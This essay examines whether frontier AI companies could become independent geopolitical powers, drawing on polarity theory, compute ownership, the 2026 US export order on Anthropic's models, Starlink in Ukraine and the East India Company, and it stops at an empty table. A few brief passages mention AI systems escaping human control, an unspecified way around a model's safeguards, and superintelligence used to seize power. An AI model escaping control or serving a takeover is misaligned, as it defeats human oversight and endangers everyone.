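# Private Companies as Holders of Decisive Strategic Technology

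## What does it mean for a company to hold a decisive technology?

The balance of power is one of the oldest ideas in the study of international politics. States have no higher authority to protect them, so each must provide for its own security. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they tend to build up arms or form alliances against it, which scholars call balancing. A pole is an actor strong enough in all major areas that the others must plan around it. Polarity is the number of poles in a system, which can be unipolar (one), bipolar (two) or multipolar (more than two). Europe before 1914 was multipolar. The United States and the Soviet Union were the two poles of the Cold War, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States as the only pole for a time. Scholars disagree about whether China is now a second pole.

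By convention, every pole in international politics is a great power, and therefore a state, for good reason. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz ranked countries on their combined population and territory, resources, economy, armed strength, and political stability and competence. Only a state has all of these. A government can also tax, conscript and go to war, while a company is subject to its taxes and laws. Analysts therefore count a company's assets toward its home country's power and usually don't consider the company separately.

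Writers on AI also sometimes count companies' assets as part of national power. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines national power as all the resources and capabilities a nation can access to pursue its goals. It proposes measuring the AI part by a country's total computing power and the number of leading models it can field. On that measure, a data centre owned by Amazon adds as much to American power as an identical one owned by the Air Force. Whether that is right depends on how much the government can access. It can call on some of what its companies own, at some cost and after some delay, and the part it can direct to its own ends is its mobilizable power. Counting by country works if that part is nearly everything, but overstates what the government commands if it is much less.

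### Is AI decisive at all?

A decisive strategic technology is one that could give its holder a large and lasting military or political advantage over all rivals. Experts disagree on whether AI will meet either condition.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts published expert statements into three camps. The first expects dominance. It predicts that AI systems will eventually do most of the work of improving AI, so whoever reaches that point first, even by a few months, will pull further ahead each month. The leader will then use the systems to develop weapons: cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and drone swarms. Eventually it will be able to disarm its rivals with little effort. The second camp mostly agrees about the speed and power of AI but expects humans to lose control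 of the systems, in which case nobody holds the technology. The third expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without enabling any one actor to prevail over all others.

If the first camp is right, who owns a few companies affects the world order. If the third is right, AI companies look more like very large suppliers of something everybody needs, which is still a strategic position, though a familiar one.

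Most of the dispute is about whether a lead can last, and there is a little evidence on this. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government test from July 2026 of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that this lead is narrowing. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap in practice, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The test also provides little evidence about the dominance camp's main claim, which concerns what happens after AI research automates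 itself.

### What there is to hold

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. People loosely say that such a company "has" its model, a word that covers at least six separate powers.

Legal ownership is title to the model, the code and the machines. Custody is physical possession of the computers and of the model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that reproduce the model when copied to another machine. Know-how is the staff's ability to train the next model. Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom to release a model. Authority over use covers what people may do with the model once they have it. Lawyers and economists call the claim on profits cash-flow rights, and distinguish it from control rights, the power to decide what the firm does.

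Take a typical American case, a model whose developer rents its computers, as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) mostly do.

| Power | Developer | Cloud provider | Investors | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Owns the model and code | Owns most of the chips | Own shares in the developer | Owns none of it |
| Custody | Controls access to the weights | Runs the machines on which the weights sit | None | None |
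| Know-how | Employs the people who train models | Knows how to build and run data centres | None | Tests models, trains none at the frontier |
| Release authority | Decides by default | Decides what its own service offers | Indirect, through board seats or votes | Blocked access in June 2026, on contested legal grounds |
| Authority over use | Writes the terms and builds in refusals | Adds terms for its own customers | None | Makes the law; can narrow who the users are |
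| Claim on profits | Spends revenue on the next model | Earns rent, and sometimes sales revenue | Hold the main claim | Collects tax |

Cloud providers hold more of the technology than most people expect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the large clouds also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, so working copies of the weights presumably run on machines the developers do not own. What a cloud provider could do with those copies depends on encryption and on contracts that outsiders seldom see.

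A company can also design a model while another company keeps the income from selling it. OpenAI used to receive only 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models from Microsoft's own machines, and since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received none, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Some firms are both suppliers and investors, such as Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's computing and have both invested in Anthropic.

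Google's own models are a much simpler case. One parent company owns the laboratory, the chips, the cloud service and the profits, so only the government's role is separate.

On 2 June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department exempted a set of trusted partners from the Mythos 5 requirement on 26 June and withdrew the licensing order on 30 June, according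 to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

The legal basis was thin. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but Anthropic complied within hours, and its compliance is probably a better guide than the law to who had release authority that month. Another developer acted without an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

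Stopping a release is a limited power, though. The order kept a model from its users for a couple of weeks, but it did not give the government the weights or make Anthropic's researchers work on a problem the government chose. A state that wants to use a technology against a rival needs something of that kind.

### Who owns the inputs

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world was the US government's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips and delivered more than fifty times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using a dataset of about 500 systems. Companies' share of the total computing performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%.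 Public capacity still grew over those years, but more slowly. Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, estimates that it grew 1.8 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for private capacity.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity because many owners publish little, but Pilz and colleagues think its shares are broadly representative. They place about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China. Counting by country shows an American lead, but companies hold 80% of the capacity, so it is unclear how much of that lead Washington can direct.

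A later estimate works from chip sales and so catches much more of the total. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its method credits rented chips to the landlord. By use, the order looks different:

| Developer | Estimated AI computing in use, December 2025 (equivalent Nvidia H100 chips) | 90% interval |
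|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals are wide, and OpenAI may not actually be ahead of Google DeepMind. But Epoch AI estimates that two of the three largest users of chips own hardly any, so a government would identify different companies if it ranked them by ownership rather than use.

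The money is also mostly private. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while US government contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. Capital spending is larger still. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts large US technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $420 billion in 2025. Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026) reports that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta is expected to exceed $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level.

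Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and reaches as much as $828 billion:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion |

He compares this with US defence spending of roughly $1 trillion this fiscal year. The companies' totals include some spending on things other than AI, and the defence budget covers soldiers and fuel as well as equipment. Even after a large discount for these differences, the five firms are investing on a scale that until recently only governments reached.

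Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. Governments paid for, built and owned that technology from the start, in the United States under a legal state monopoly.

### Why a firm's aims can differ from its government's

The aims of a company and a government very often coincide. An AI developer wants cheap power, quick permits and large government contracts, and a government that wants national leadership in AI is happy to help. Their differences become visible when one of them has to give something up.

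Investors want their money back. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders, all but Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that they invested more than their operations brought in. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most commercial frontier laboratories carry a level of debt relative to income that few other industries would tolerate. A company in that position needs sales soon and in every market open to it. Holding back a finished model for a year for national security reasons might suit a defence ministry but ruin the developer. Some of the investors are foreign, which complicates matters further.

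These companies also serve foreign customers, and OpenAI has around a billion users worldwide. When Anthropic's two models became unavailable in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. This was a side effect for the Commerce Department, but Anthropic lost business, and every customer abroad had a reason to look for a supplier whose government could not cut off access.

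Founders of AI companies tend to have unusually strong views about what they are building. In one statement that Amadori and colleagues collected, Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders describe their company, Safe Superintelligence, as having "one goal and one product". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that AI companies in the United States and other democracies must have better models than China's. Most of Washington agrees. But the view is his own, and if the government's policy changed, only the law or the loss of his job would oblige him to follow.

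Staff matter because they carry the know-how with them. Many of the people who can train a frontier model are not citizens of the country where they work. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from their own company's newest models, and the department's second letter had to restore their access to Mythos 5. A government will find it hard to treat the same researchers as both a security risk and a national asset.

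Competition discourages caution. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a race of frequent releases with small improvements, in which no laboratory has a lasting technical defence against the others. They suggest, more speculatively, that some of the companies' warnings about the dangers of their own models also serve as publicity. Companies in the same country also compete with each other. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. According to Mayer Brown, citing public reports, the June order came after a US company raised concerns with senior officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

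## Can a company count as a pole?

A company that has its own aims and holds assets its government needs looks a little like a power. Whether it belongs in the count of great powers depends on the purpose of the count. Waltz wanted polarity mainly to explain how great powers form alliances and how stable the peace between them is, so he set a demanding test for inclusion.

### Waltz's test

Waltz ranked states by their combined score on all the capabilities on his list, so strength in one is not enough to put a state in the top rank. In the late 1970s Japan had one of the world's largest economies, but it had a small military and relied on American protection, and Waltz counted only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers. The reasoning is that a rival can exploit whatever a state lacks, by threatening a rich country that has no arms or outlasting a well-armed one that cannot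 feed itself.

Critics had already pointed to multinational firms when Waltz wrote. He accepted that states were never the only actors in international politics, but argued that a theory defines a structure by its major actors, much as economists define a market by its major firms. He added that governments set the terms on which companies operate, and may leave them alone for decades and then rewrite the rules in a crisis. He also bet that the countries he listed, including the United States and perhaps even Uganda, were more likely to be around in a hundred years than Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson.

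The bet has had mixed results. Ford, IBM, Shell and Unilever are all still trading, while the Soviet Union, which was on his list of countries, lasted only another twelve years. But companies find it harder to stay at the top than to survive. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, compares them with countries in his contribution to *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a forum of short essays on technology billionaires. None of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was among the ten largest in 2025, whereas the lists of the ten largest national economies in those years overlap by 80%.

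Waltz also wrote that his state-centred theory would need replacing if other actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, not just a few minor states. This is a fair test for AI companies because he set it long before any of them existed.

The scholars he was answering had mostly made a smaller claim. In their collection *Transnational Relations and World Politics* (1972), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye examined cross-border dealings in which at least one party is not a government. They argued that such dealings constrain governments, give some of them new ways to influence others, and allow some private organisations to run their own foreign policies. *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), by John Stopford and Susan Strange, drew on research in Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya to describe a "triangular diplomacy" in which governments bargain with governments, firms with firms, and governments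 with firms. A developing country that wanted jobs and technology had to offer a multinational something in return, and often got the worse of the deal.

None of this makes the firm a pole. A mining company can dictate terms to a poor government without changing Washington's or Beijing's calculations. But Stopford and Strange did show that companies do not simply carry out their home governments' wishes, and many counts of national power still rest on the assumption that they do.

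### The technopolar argument

In 2021 Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, wrote that the world was entering a "technopolar moment" in which a handful of technology companies rival states for geopolitical influence. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he argues that earlier giants such as the East India Company and Exxon worked in physical space and through governments, while technology companies created the digital space in which people increasingly live, and they write its rules. His main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter removed a sitting president from their services, and Amazon, Apple and Google shut out Parler, a social network that rioters had used.

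Bremmer sorted the companies by outlook. Globalists want states to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere, national champions serve their home government, and techno-utopians have founders who expect to replace the nation-state. He conceded that governments' laws create corporations, and that their servers, money and staff all sit on some state's territory. He thought states could rein companies in, but left open whether they would. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) goes further, suggesting that competition between states and technology companies may shape this century's balance of power as much as competition between the United States and China.

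The Harvard scholar Stephen Walt replied to Bremmer within weeks, and Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces the core of his column. Walt argues that in an emergency people turn to their government, not to Apple's chief executive. Governments grant companies limited liability and legal personhood, and governments decide when to use force. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales.

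In *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, written soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Drezner objects that companies depend on states more than states depend on companies. He cites new American limits on chip sales to China, which went ahead although they hurt American firms, Beijing's refusal to let TikTok's owner sell it to an American buyer, and Musk's need for Saudi money and the goodwill of European regulators. Some of his evidence has aged badly. He took the collapse in Meta's share price as a sign of how brief corporate power is, but Meta is now one of the biggest investors in AI. The chip controls have held up better. But both they and the Huawei case show governments stopping companies from doing things, and a government that wants to win a technological race also has to get companies to do things.

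In 2021 Bremmer sketched three possible futures: companies win control of digital space, states take it back, or companies replace states altogether. By 2025 he had changed his mind, and in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* he says that none of them came about. He sees a "technopolar" United States, where a few companies and their leaders shape national policy, facing a China where companies serve the Communist Party. He attributes the change to the fact that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology can't grow without state support, so founders who once hoped to escape the state now try to capture it. In the longer essay behind this piece, reprinted in TEW List's *The Clash of Governments and Big Tech*, Bremmer adds that foreign governments hesitate to regulate American technology firms because they fear Washington's reaction.

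This revision concedes more than it seems to, because its two poles are the United States and China, as a follower of Waltz would count them. Its remaining claim is about who decides what the American pole does. AI also fits the 2021 version worse than social media did. Bremmer's companies were strong because they ruled a digital realm beyond governments' reach, but a frontier model needs chips, power stations and very large buildings, all of them on some state's territory.

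The political scientist Swati Srivastava takes a position between the two sides. Her *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* (2022) distinguishes sovereignty as people imagine it, a single indivisible authority, from sovereignty in practice, where public and private bodies have long performed its tasks together. Her cases range from the East India Company to Blackwater, the security contractor that worked for the US government in Iraq. On this view, nobody needs to choose between state and company, and it is more useful to find out which of them does which task, and on what terms. This describes the AI industry well, since governments, cloud providers and developers divide the powers over a model. It is less helpful for predicting what happens when the partners want different things, which is when a rival government most needs to know who is in charge.

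The essays that Atal and colleagues collected disagree along similar lines. Maha Rafi Atal sees founders who want to be sovereigns, and notes that two-tier share structures, which give founders extra votes, let them pursue political aims even at the expense of profit. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue instead that Washington drew the companies into its own strategy as rivalry with China sharpened, and that recent events have shown the billionaires to be "anything but independent". Alina Utrata argues that the power lies in infrastructure, because a company that runs a computer system on which a government depends can switch it off and so does not have to lobby anyone. Erin Lockwood suggests treating someone like Musk as an individual who shapes world politics, as Waltz's earlier work did with political leaders.

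### Scoring an AI developer

If a large frontier developer applied for great-power status, Waltz's list would give roughly these results.

| Capability | What a frontier developer has | Rivals a great power? |
|---|---|---|
| Population and territory | A few thousand staff, who can resign; customers it cannot tax or conscript; some offices | No |
| Resources | Over a million advanced chips in use, mostly rented, and electricity from other companies | In computing only |
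| Economy | Large revenue and investment, much of it other people's money | Rivals a small country |
| Armed strength | None, though its models can help with cyberattacks | No |
| Political stability and competence | Rare technical skill; leadership that investors, staff or a court can unseat | Mixed |

The last row needs some explanation. Governments cannot match the technical skill of the leading laboratories. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that these laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators, and that they have become both indispensable partners of states and geopolitical actors themselves. But they are not especially stable, and similar instability in a government would worry its allies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within a week nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave and he was back.

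SpaceX is a stronger candidate, since it launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite network and now owns an AI developer. But it has no army, and Starbase, the company town around its Texas launch site, exists under Texas law.

No developer passes, and on most rows the result isn't close. The best argument against taking that as final is that Waltz's rule assumes capabilities convert into one another slowly. If the dominance camp is right about AI, the holder of the best system could turn that one capability into the others. Segal writes that laboratories with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in all fields, could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or devise exotic weapons to seize power. But a company would have to do this before the government could react, starting from data centres that police can enter. Nobody has evidence on whether a company could succeed.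 Until one does, rivals have to plan for the situation the table describes.

### Why revenue and market value mislead

World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won’t Run the World* notes how often people call corporations "colossal" compared with smaller countries. These comparisons usually set a company's revenue or stock-market value against a country's gross domestic product (GDP), but neither measures the same thing as GDP.

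GDP is the sum of every producer's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other producers. Revenue is sales without that subtraction. In an example with invented round numbers, an AI developer sells $50 billion of services in a year. It pays a cloud company $30 billion for computing and other suppliers $5 billion. The cloud company spends $10 billion on electricity and outside services. For simplicity, suppose those last suppliers buy nothing from other producers.

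| | Sales | Bought from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $50 billion | $35 billion | $15 billion |
| Cloud company | $30 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Other suppliers | $15 billion | $0 | $15 billion |
| Total | $95 billion | $45 billion | $50 billion |

The developer's revenue makes it look as big as a country with a GDP of $50 billion, but its value added is less than a third of that. Adding up the firms' revenues exaggerates their size further, because the $95 billion total counts the same computing twice. National accountants can treat training a model as investment, which would raise the developer's value added, but not to the level of its revenue. AI developers are an extreme case because they buy so much of what they sell from other firms.

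Even value added overstates a company's power relative to a country's. The country's government might collect 30% of GDP in taxes, or $15 billion, every year without having to sell anything. The developer's $15 billion in value added has to cover wages first, and it keeps earning the rest only while customers keep buying.

Market value is what investors would pay today for a company's expected future profits, while GDP is one year's output. It would be fairer to compare a $1 trillion company with a country's total wealth, which is usually several times its annual output. Market value also changes with opinion. Tesla's factories changed little between December 2024 and early April 2025, but Lockwood notes that the company lost nearly half its value in that time, while Musk was cutting government agencies and protesters were picketing showrooms.

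A comparison of companies with states should use the same measure for both, such as investment. By that measure, the largest technology companies reach the scale of great powers, but investment measures only one item on Waltz's list.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The strongest evidence for companies as independent powers is Ukraine's use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX delivered terminals within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, which, according to Bremmer, kept Ukraine online and able to keep fighting. Ukraine has relied on Starlink ever since for military communications, drones, hospitals and schools.

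Accounts of what Musk did next often conflate two events, one of which concerns Crimea. Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage there so that its naval drones could attack Russian ships, and Musk refused, saying he feared escalation. According to Bremmer, even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch coverage off. Musk replied that it had never been on near Crimea and that he had declined a request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction. Declining a request is less drastic than cutting off an ally during an attack, but either would have left the Ukrainian drones useless.

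The other event concerns Kherson, a southern region that Ukraine was retaking in September 2022. In a Reuters investigation carried by Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage there. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the same investigation, employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the cut probably affected Russian-held areas too. This allegation is more serious, and it rests on unnamed sources. Utrata goes further than those sources, writing that Musk acted deliberately to thwart the counteroffensive.

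The American government's response may be the most telling part. Lockwood quotes a senior Pentagon official who recalled a series of meetings about what the department could do and said it could not even hold Musk in breach of contract. Although the United States had the most powerful military in the world, its under secretary of defence for policy had to telephone Musk, a private citizen, and ask for a favour.

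Governments then set about reducing that dependence. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which gave it terms to enforce. Russia, meanwhile, had been obtaining terminals despite US sanctions and mounting them on attack drones. Early in 2026 the Ukrainian government adopted a "whitelist" of registered terminals (UNN, *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*), and SpaceX blocked all others. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova et al., 2026) quotes an adviser to the defence minister who claimed that Russian command and control had collapsed. One Russian military blogger admitted that there were "no alternatives at all, right now", while another said that the radios still worked. Some Ukrainian units also lost their connection.

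The whitelist was a Ukrainian government decision that only SpaceX could carry out. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*, the defence ministry asked for US approval, and for more than $1 billion, to use the service inside Russia. Ukraine's 2022 request about Crimea had gone to Musk instead. The US government can also benefit from Ukraine's dependence on Starlink. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off while pressing for a minerals deal. Musk denied it, and Taggart and Schindler attribute the threat to Musk. If Reuters was right, the threat came from the US government, which was using a company's network.

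Russia is building a replacement for Starlink. Katola (2026), in *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*, reports that Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms behind Rassvet, a satellite network intended for the command vehicles of Iskander missiles, among other uses. The firms include the state space corporation Roscosmos, which launches the satellites. By building Rassvet, Russia is balancing against power that partly belongs to a company.

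Two armies had to plan around SpaceX, as others must plan around a pole, but only in one area, so the case does not settle the matter in Bremmer's favour. In the 1970s every industrial country planned around Saudi oil, yet nobody called Saudi Arabia a great power. Starlink shows that a company can temporarily hold a veto over a particular operation. How long the veto lasts depends on how fast governments write contracts, find another supplier or build their own system.

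### National power and state power

*From Wealth to Power* (1998), by the American journalist and political scientist Fareed Zakaria, offers a better tool for this kind of case. It tries to explain why the United States grew into one of the richest countries in the world after the Civil War but kept a tiny army and an ageing navy and passed up several chances to expand. In 1867 Secretary of State William Seward arranged to buy the Danish West Indies, but the Senate never ratified the treaty. In 1870 the Senate rejected President Grant's treaty to annex the Dominican Republic. Theories that judge a country's power by its resources predict that the United States would have been much more assertive.

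Zakaria argues that governments, not nations, make foreign policy. National power is everything a country has. State power is the part of it the government can extract for its own purposes, and it depends on both the size of national power and the strength of the state. In the 1870s, the U.S. federal government had few officials, little revenue and a Congress that blocked the president. Expansion followed as the presidency and the administration grew stronger towards the end of the century. Mobilizable power is nearly the same idea as state power.

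Starlink is easier to understand by asking how much control a government has over a service at a given time than by asking whether a company is a pole. In September 2022, a count of countries' space assets would have included Starlink's satellites in American national power, but the US government had almost no control over coverage near Crimea. A year later, with a contract in place, it had more control, although the company and its owner were the same. A count of poles would have missed that change.

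State power also depends on what the government wants done. In June 2026 Washington got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn within hours, but getting a company to do particular work is harder. Segal describes how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and labelled it a supply chain risk while Anthropic's model was supporting American operations in Iran. He writes that China's government plainly commands its technology companies, even where its interests differ from theirs. Equal holdings of chips and models would therefore give Beijing and Washington unequal state power.

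Zakaria's model describes governments drawing on society for their own purposes, but it overlooks that state power can also serve companies. In early 2025, when Musk was both running SpaceX and leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, the US ambassador to the Gambia threatened cuts in American aid to press the country's communications ministry to license Starlink, according to Lockwood. Lesotho promised a licence in exchange for American goodwill. The embassies' influence was state power in Zakaria's sense, and it benefited a company. Musk held his government position only with the president's consent. He left at the end of May 2025, and within days the two men were feuding in public.

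## What did the East India Company show about a company that governed and fought?

The English East India Company had its own army, courts and coinage, and eventually ruled far more people than lived in Britain. By comparison, Starlink gave SpaceX a say over particular operations in one war. No private company has come closer than the East India Company to being a power in its own right, so people who worry about technology companies often mention it. Historians call it a company-state, meaning a trading company chartered to exercise powers of government. The other leading example is its main rival, the Dutch East India Company.

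### What the charters granted

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a 15-year monopoly of English trade from the Cape of Good Hope east to the Strait of Magellan, according to Lancaster University's *East India Company*. The Crown could end the arrangement on two years' notice if it harmed the state. The merchants could make laws for their own people and punish offenders, as long as those laws did not contradict English ones.

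The English company's original charter did not expressly let it wage war or conduct diplomacy. *The Rise of the Company-State*, a teaching site on the English and Dutch companies, contrasts it with the Dutch charter of 1602. Dutch officials had pushed several smaller firms to merge, and article 35 of the charter gave the new company the right to fight and negotiate. Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) traces how the English company gained similar powers later in the century. From 1661 it could send out warships and soldiers, choose their commanders, and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 it received Bombay, which Charles II had acquired in his Portuguese wife's dowry, and from 1677 it could mint money.

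Rulers gave all this away mainly because they could not do the job themselves. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, note that early modern governments struggled to administer even their home territories, and that England had no permanent public debt until 1694. A voyage to Asia took about five months each way. Granting a monopoly cost the treasury nothing and gave private investors a reason to take the risk.

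Companies also worked better than the alternatives. Merchants had usually pooled money for one voyage and divided the proceeds afterwards, so one bad trip could ruin them. The companies kept their capital permanently and could survive a failed voyage. They had their own armed ships, which was cheaper and more reliable than paying someone else for protection. The English company let its employees trade for themselves and buy its shares, which gave them some reason to look after its interests when nobody in London could check on them. Its agents could also defer to Indian princes without embarrassing their king.

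The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal also wanted companies that could govern and fight, but they would not give up control, and their companies mostly failed. French nobles could settle fines by buying shares in the king's companies, which suggests that few people wanted the shares. Portugal's king threatened Jewish converts to Christianity with the Inquisition to make them invest in his Brazil Company. The English and Dutch governments got more effective companies by accepting that they would not fully control them.

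### From trader to ruler

For 150 years the English company had only a small presence in India. Linda Colley, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's book on the subject in the London Review of Books, notes that it was formally subordinate to the Mughal emperor from 1615 and seldom had more than a thousand troops. In 1717 the emperor licensed it to trade in Bengal, and within a decade Bengal supplied 70% of its trade.

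In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, attacked the company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a company officer, retook the city in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June. The historian William Dalrymple calls Plassey a "palace coup", and according to the Lowy Institute's review of his book, Bengali bankers paid the company more than £4 million to remove a ruler they disliked.

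The larger change came in 1765, when the Mughal emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By Srivastava's figures, it could now tax about 10 million people, twice the population of England. The company now had revenue from governing as well as from trade. Clive wanted to keep an Indian nawab as a figurehead so that other Europeans would not object. By 1769 he had dropped the pretence and told Parliament that the company was sovereign over 20 million people (double Srivastava's figure), with an income of five to six million pounds a year and 50,000 soldiers.

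By 1815 the East India Company's army had grown to a quarter of a million men. The company eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population. Srivastava dates this to 1800, which seems early because the company had yet to fight its last two wars against the Marathas, the strongest remaining Indian power.

### A war between companies

From 1749 to 1754 the British and French East India companies fought the Second Carnatic War in southern India, although their countries had made peace in 1748 and did not declare war on each other again until 1756. Each company supported its own candidates for the region's thrones. The English charter allowed the company to make war only on non-Christians, so it helped to fight as the ally of an Indian prince. The two companies then secretly negotiated a peace in which they divided territory, agreed which rulers to recognise, and exchanged prisoners and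 deserters.

In 1750 Britain and France were at peace, but their East India companies were at war in southern India. One side gained clients and territory, and the other armed and found allies to stop it. Balance-of-power theory describes this war quite well, as long as we count the companies as players alongside states.

A follower of Waltz could reply, with good reason, that southern India was a minor theatre and that the states took over when more was at stake. Crown and company troops fought the French together in the Third Carnatic War (1756–63), and neither company could have held out for long against a hostile European navy. But by then the companies had chosen the allies and the enemies. In 1757 the Crown's law officers, deciding how to divide the spoils, implied that two separate wars were legally under way.

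The Dutch company could also obstruct its government's diplomacy. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), which compares the old companies with SpaceX, reports that it conspired to undermine Dutch reconciliation with Portugal. In 1623 its men killed employees of the English company at Ambon, in what is now Indonesia, and the Dutch company resisted a settlement for decades although England and the Dutch Republic had common enemies in Europe.

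Firm government control did not prevent such things. The French company was largely a state enterprise, yet according to a review in Connections, a journal of global history, the French were the first to raise armies and take territory in India, and the English copied them.

### How Parliament took control back

Parliament first sought money from the company, which from 1767 paid the government £400,000 a year. In return, the state did not press its claim to Bengal's revenue. Two years later the Crown had to ask the company to give the commander of a royal ship a vote on its councils in India. The directors refused, and offered him a share in decisions about war and peace only where the king's own forces were involved.

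The company then ran out of cash. Its yearly expenses rose from £700,000 in 1765 to £1.7 million by 1773, corruption drained its funds, and Dutch smugglers took its American tea trade. A banking crisis in 1772 made the Bank of England reluctant to lend it more. By then the company's finances were so entangled with the nation's that leading politicians thought its collapse would bring down the empire. The government offered a loan, which Srivastava puts at £1.5 million, and wanted control in return.

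Accounts differ on what the state got for its loan to the company. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* describes a loan given in exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority over the Indian territories. In Srivastava's account, Parliament resolved that the company's lands, army and treaties belonged to the state "of right", but the directors answered that they would rather refuse the money. The prime minister, Lord North, then dropped the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the company's monopoly alone, because it was how Indian wealth reached Britain.

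| Date | Measure | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|
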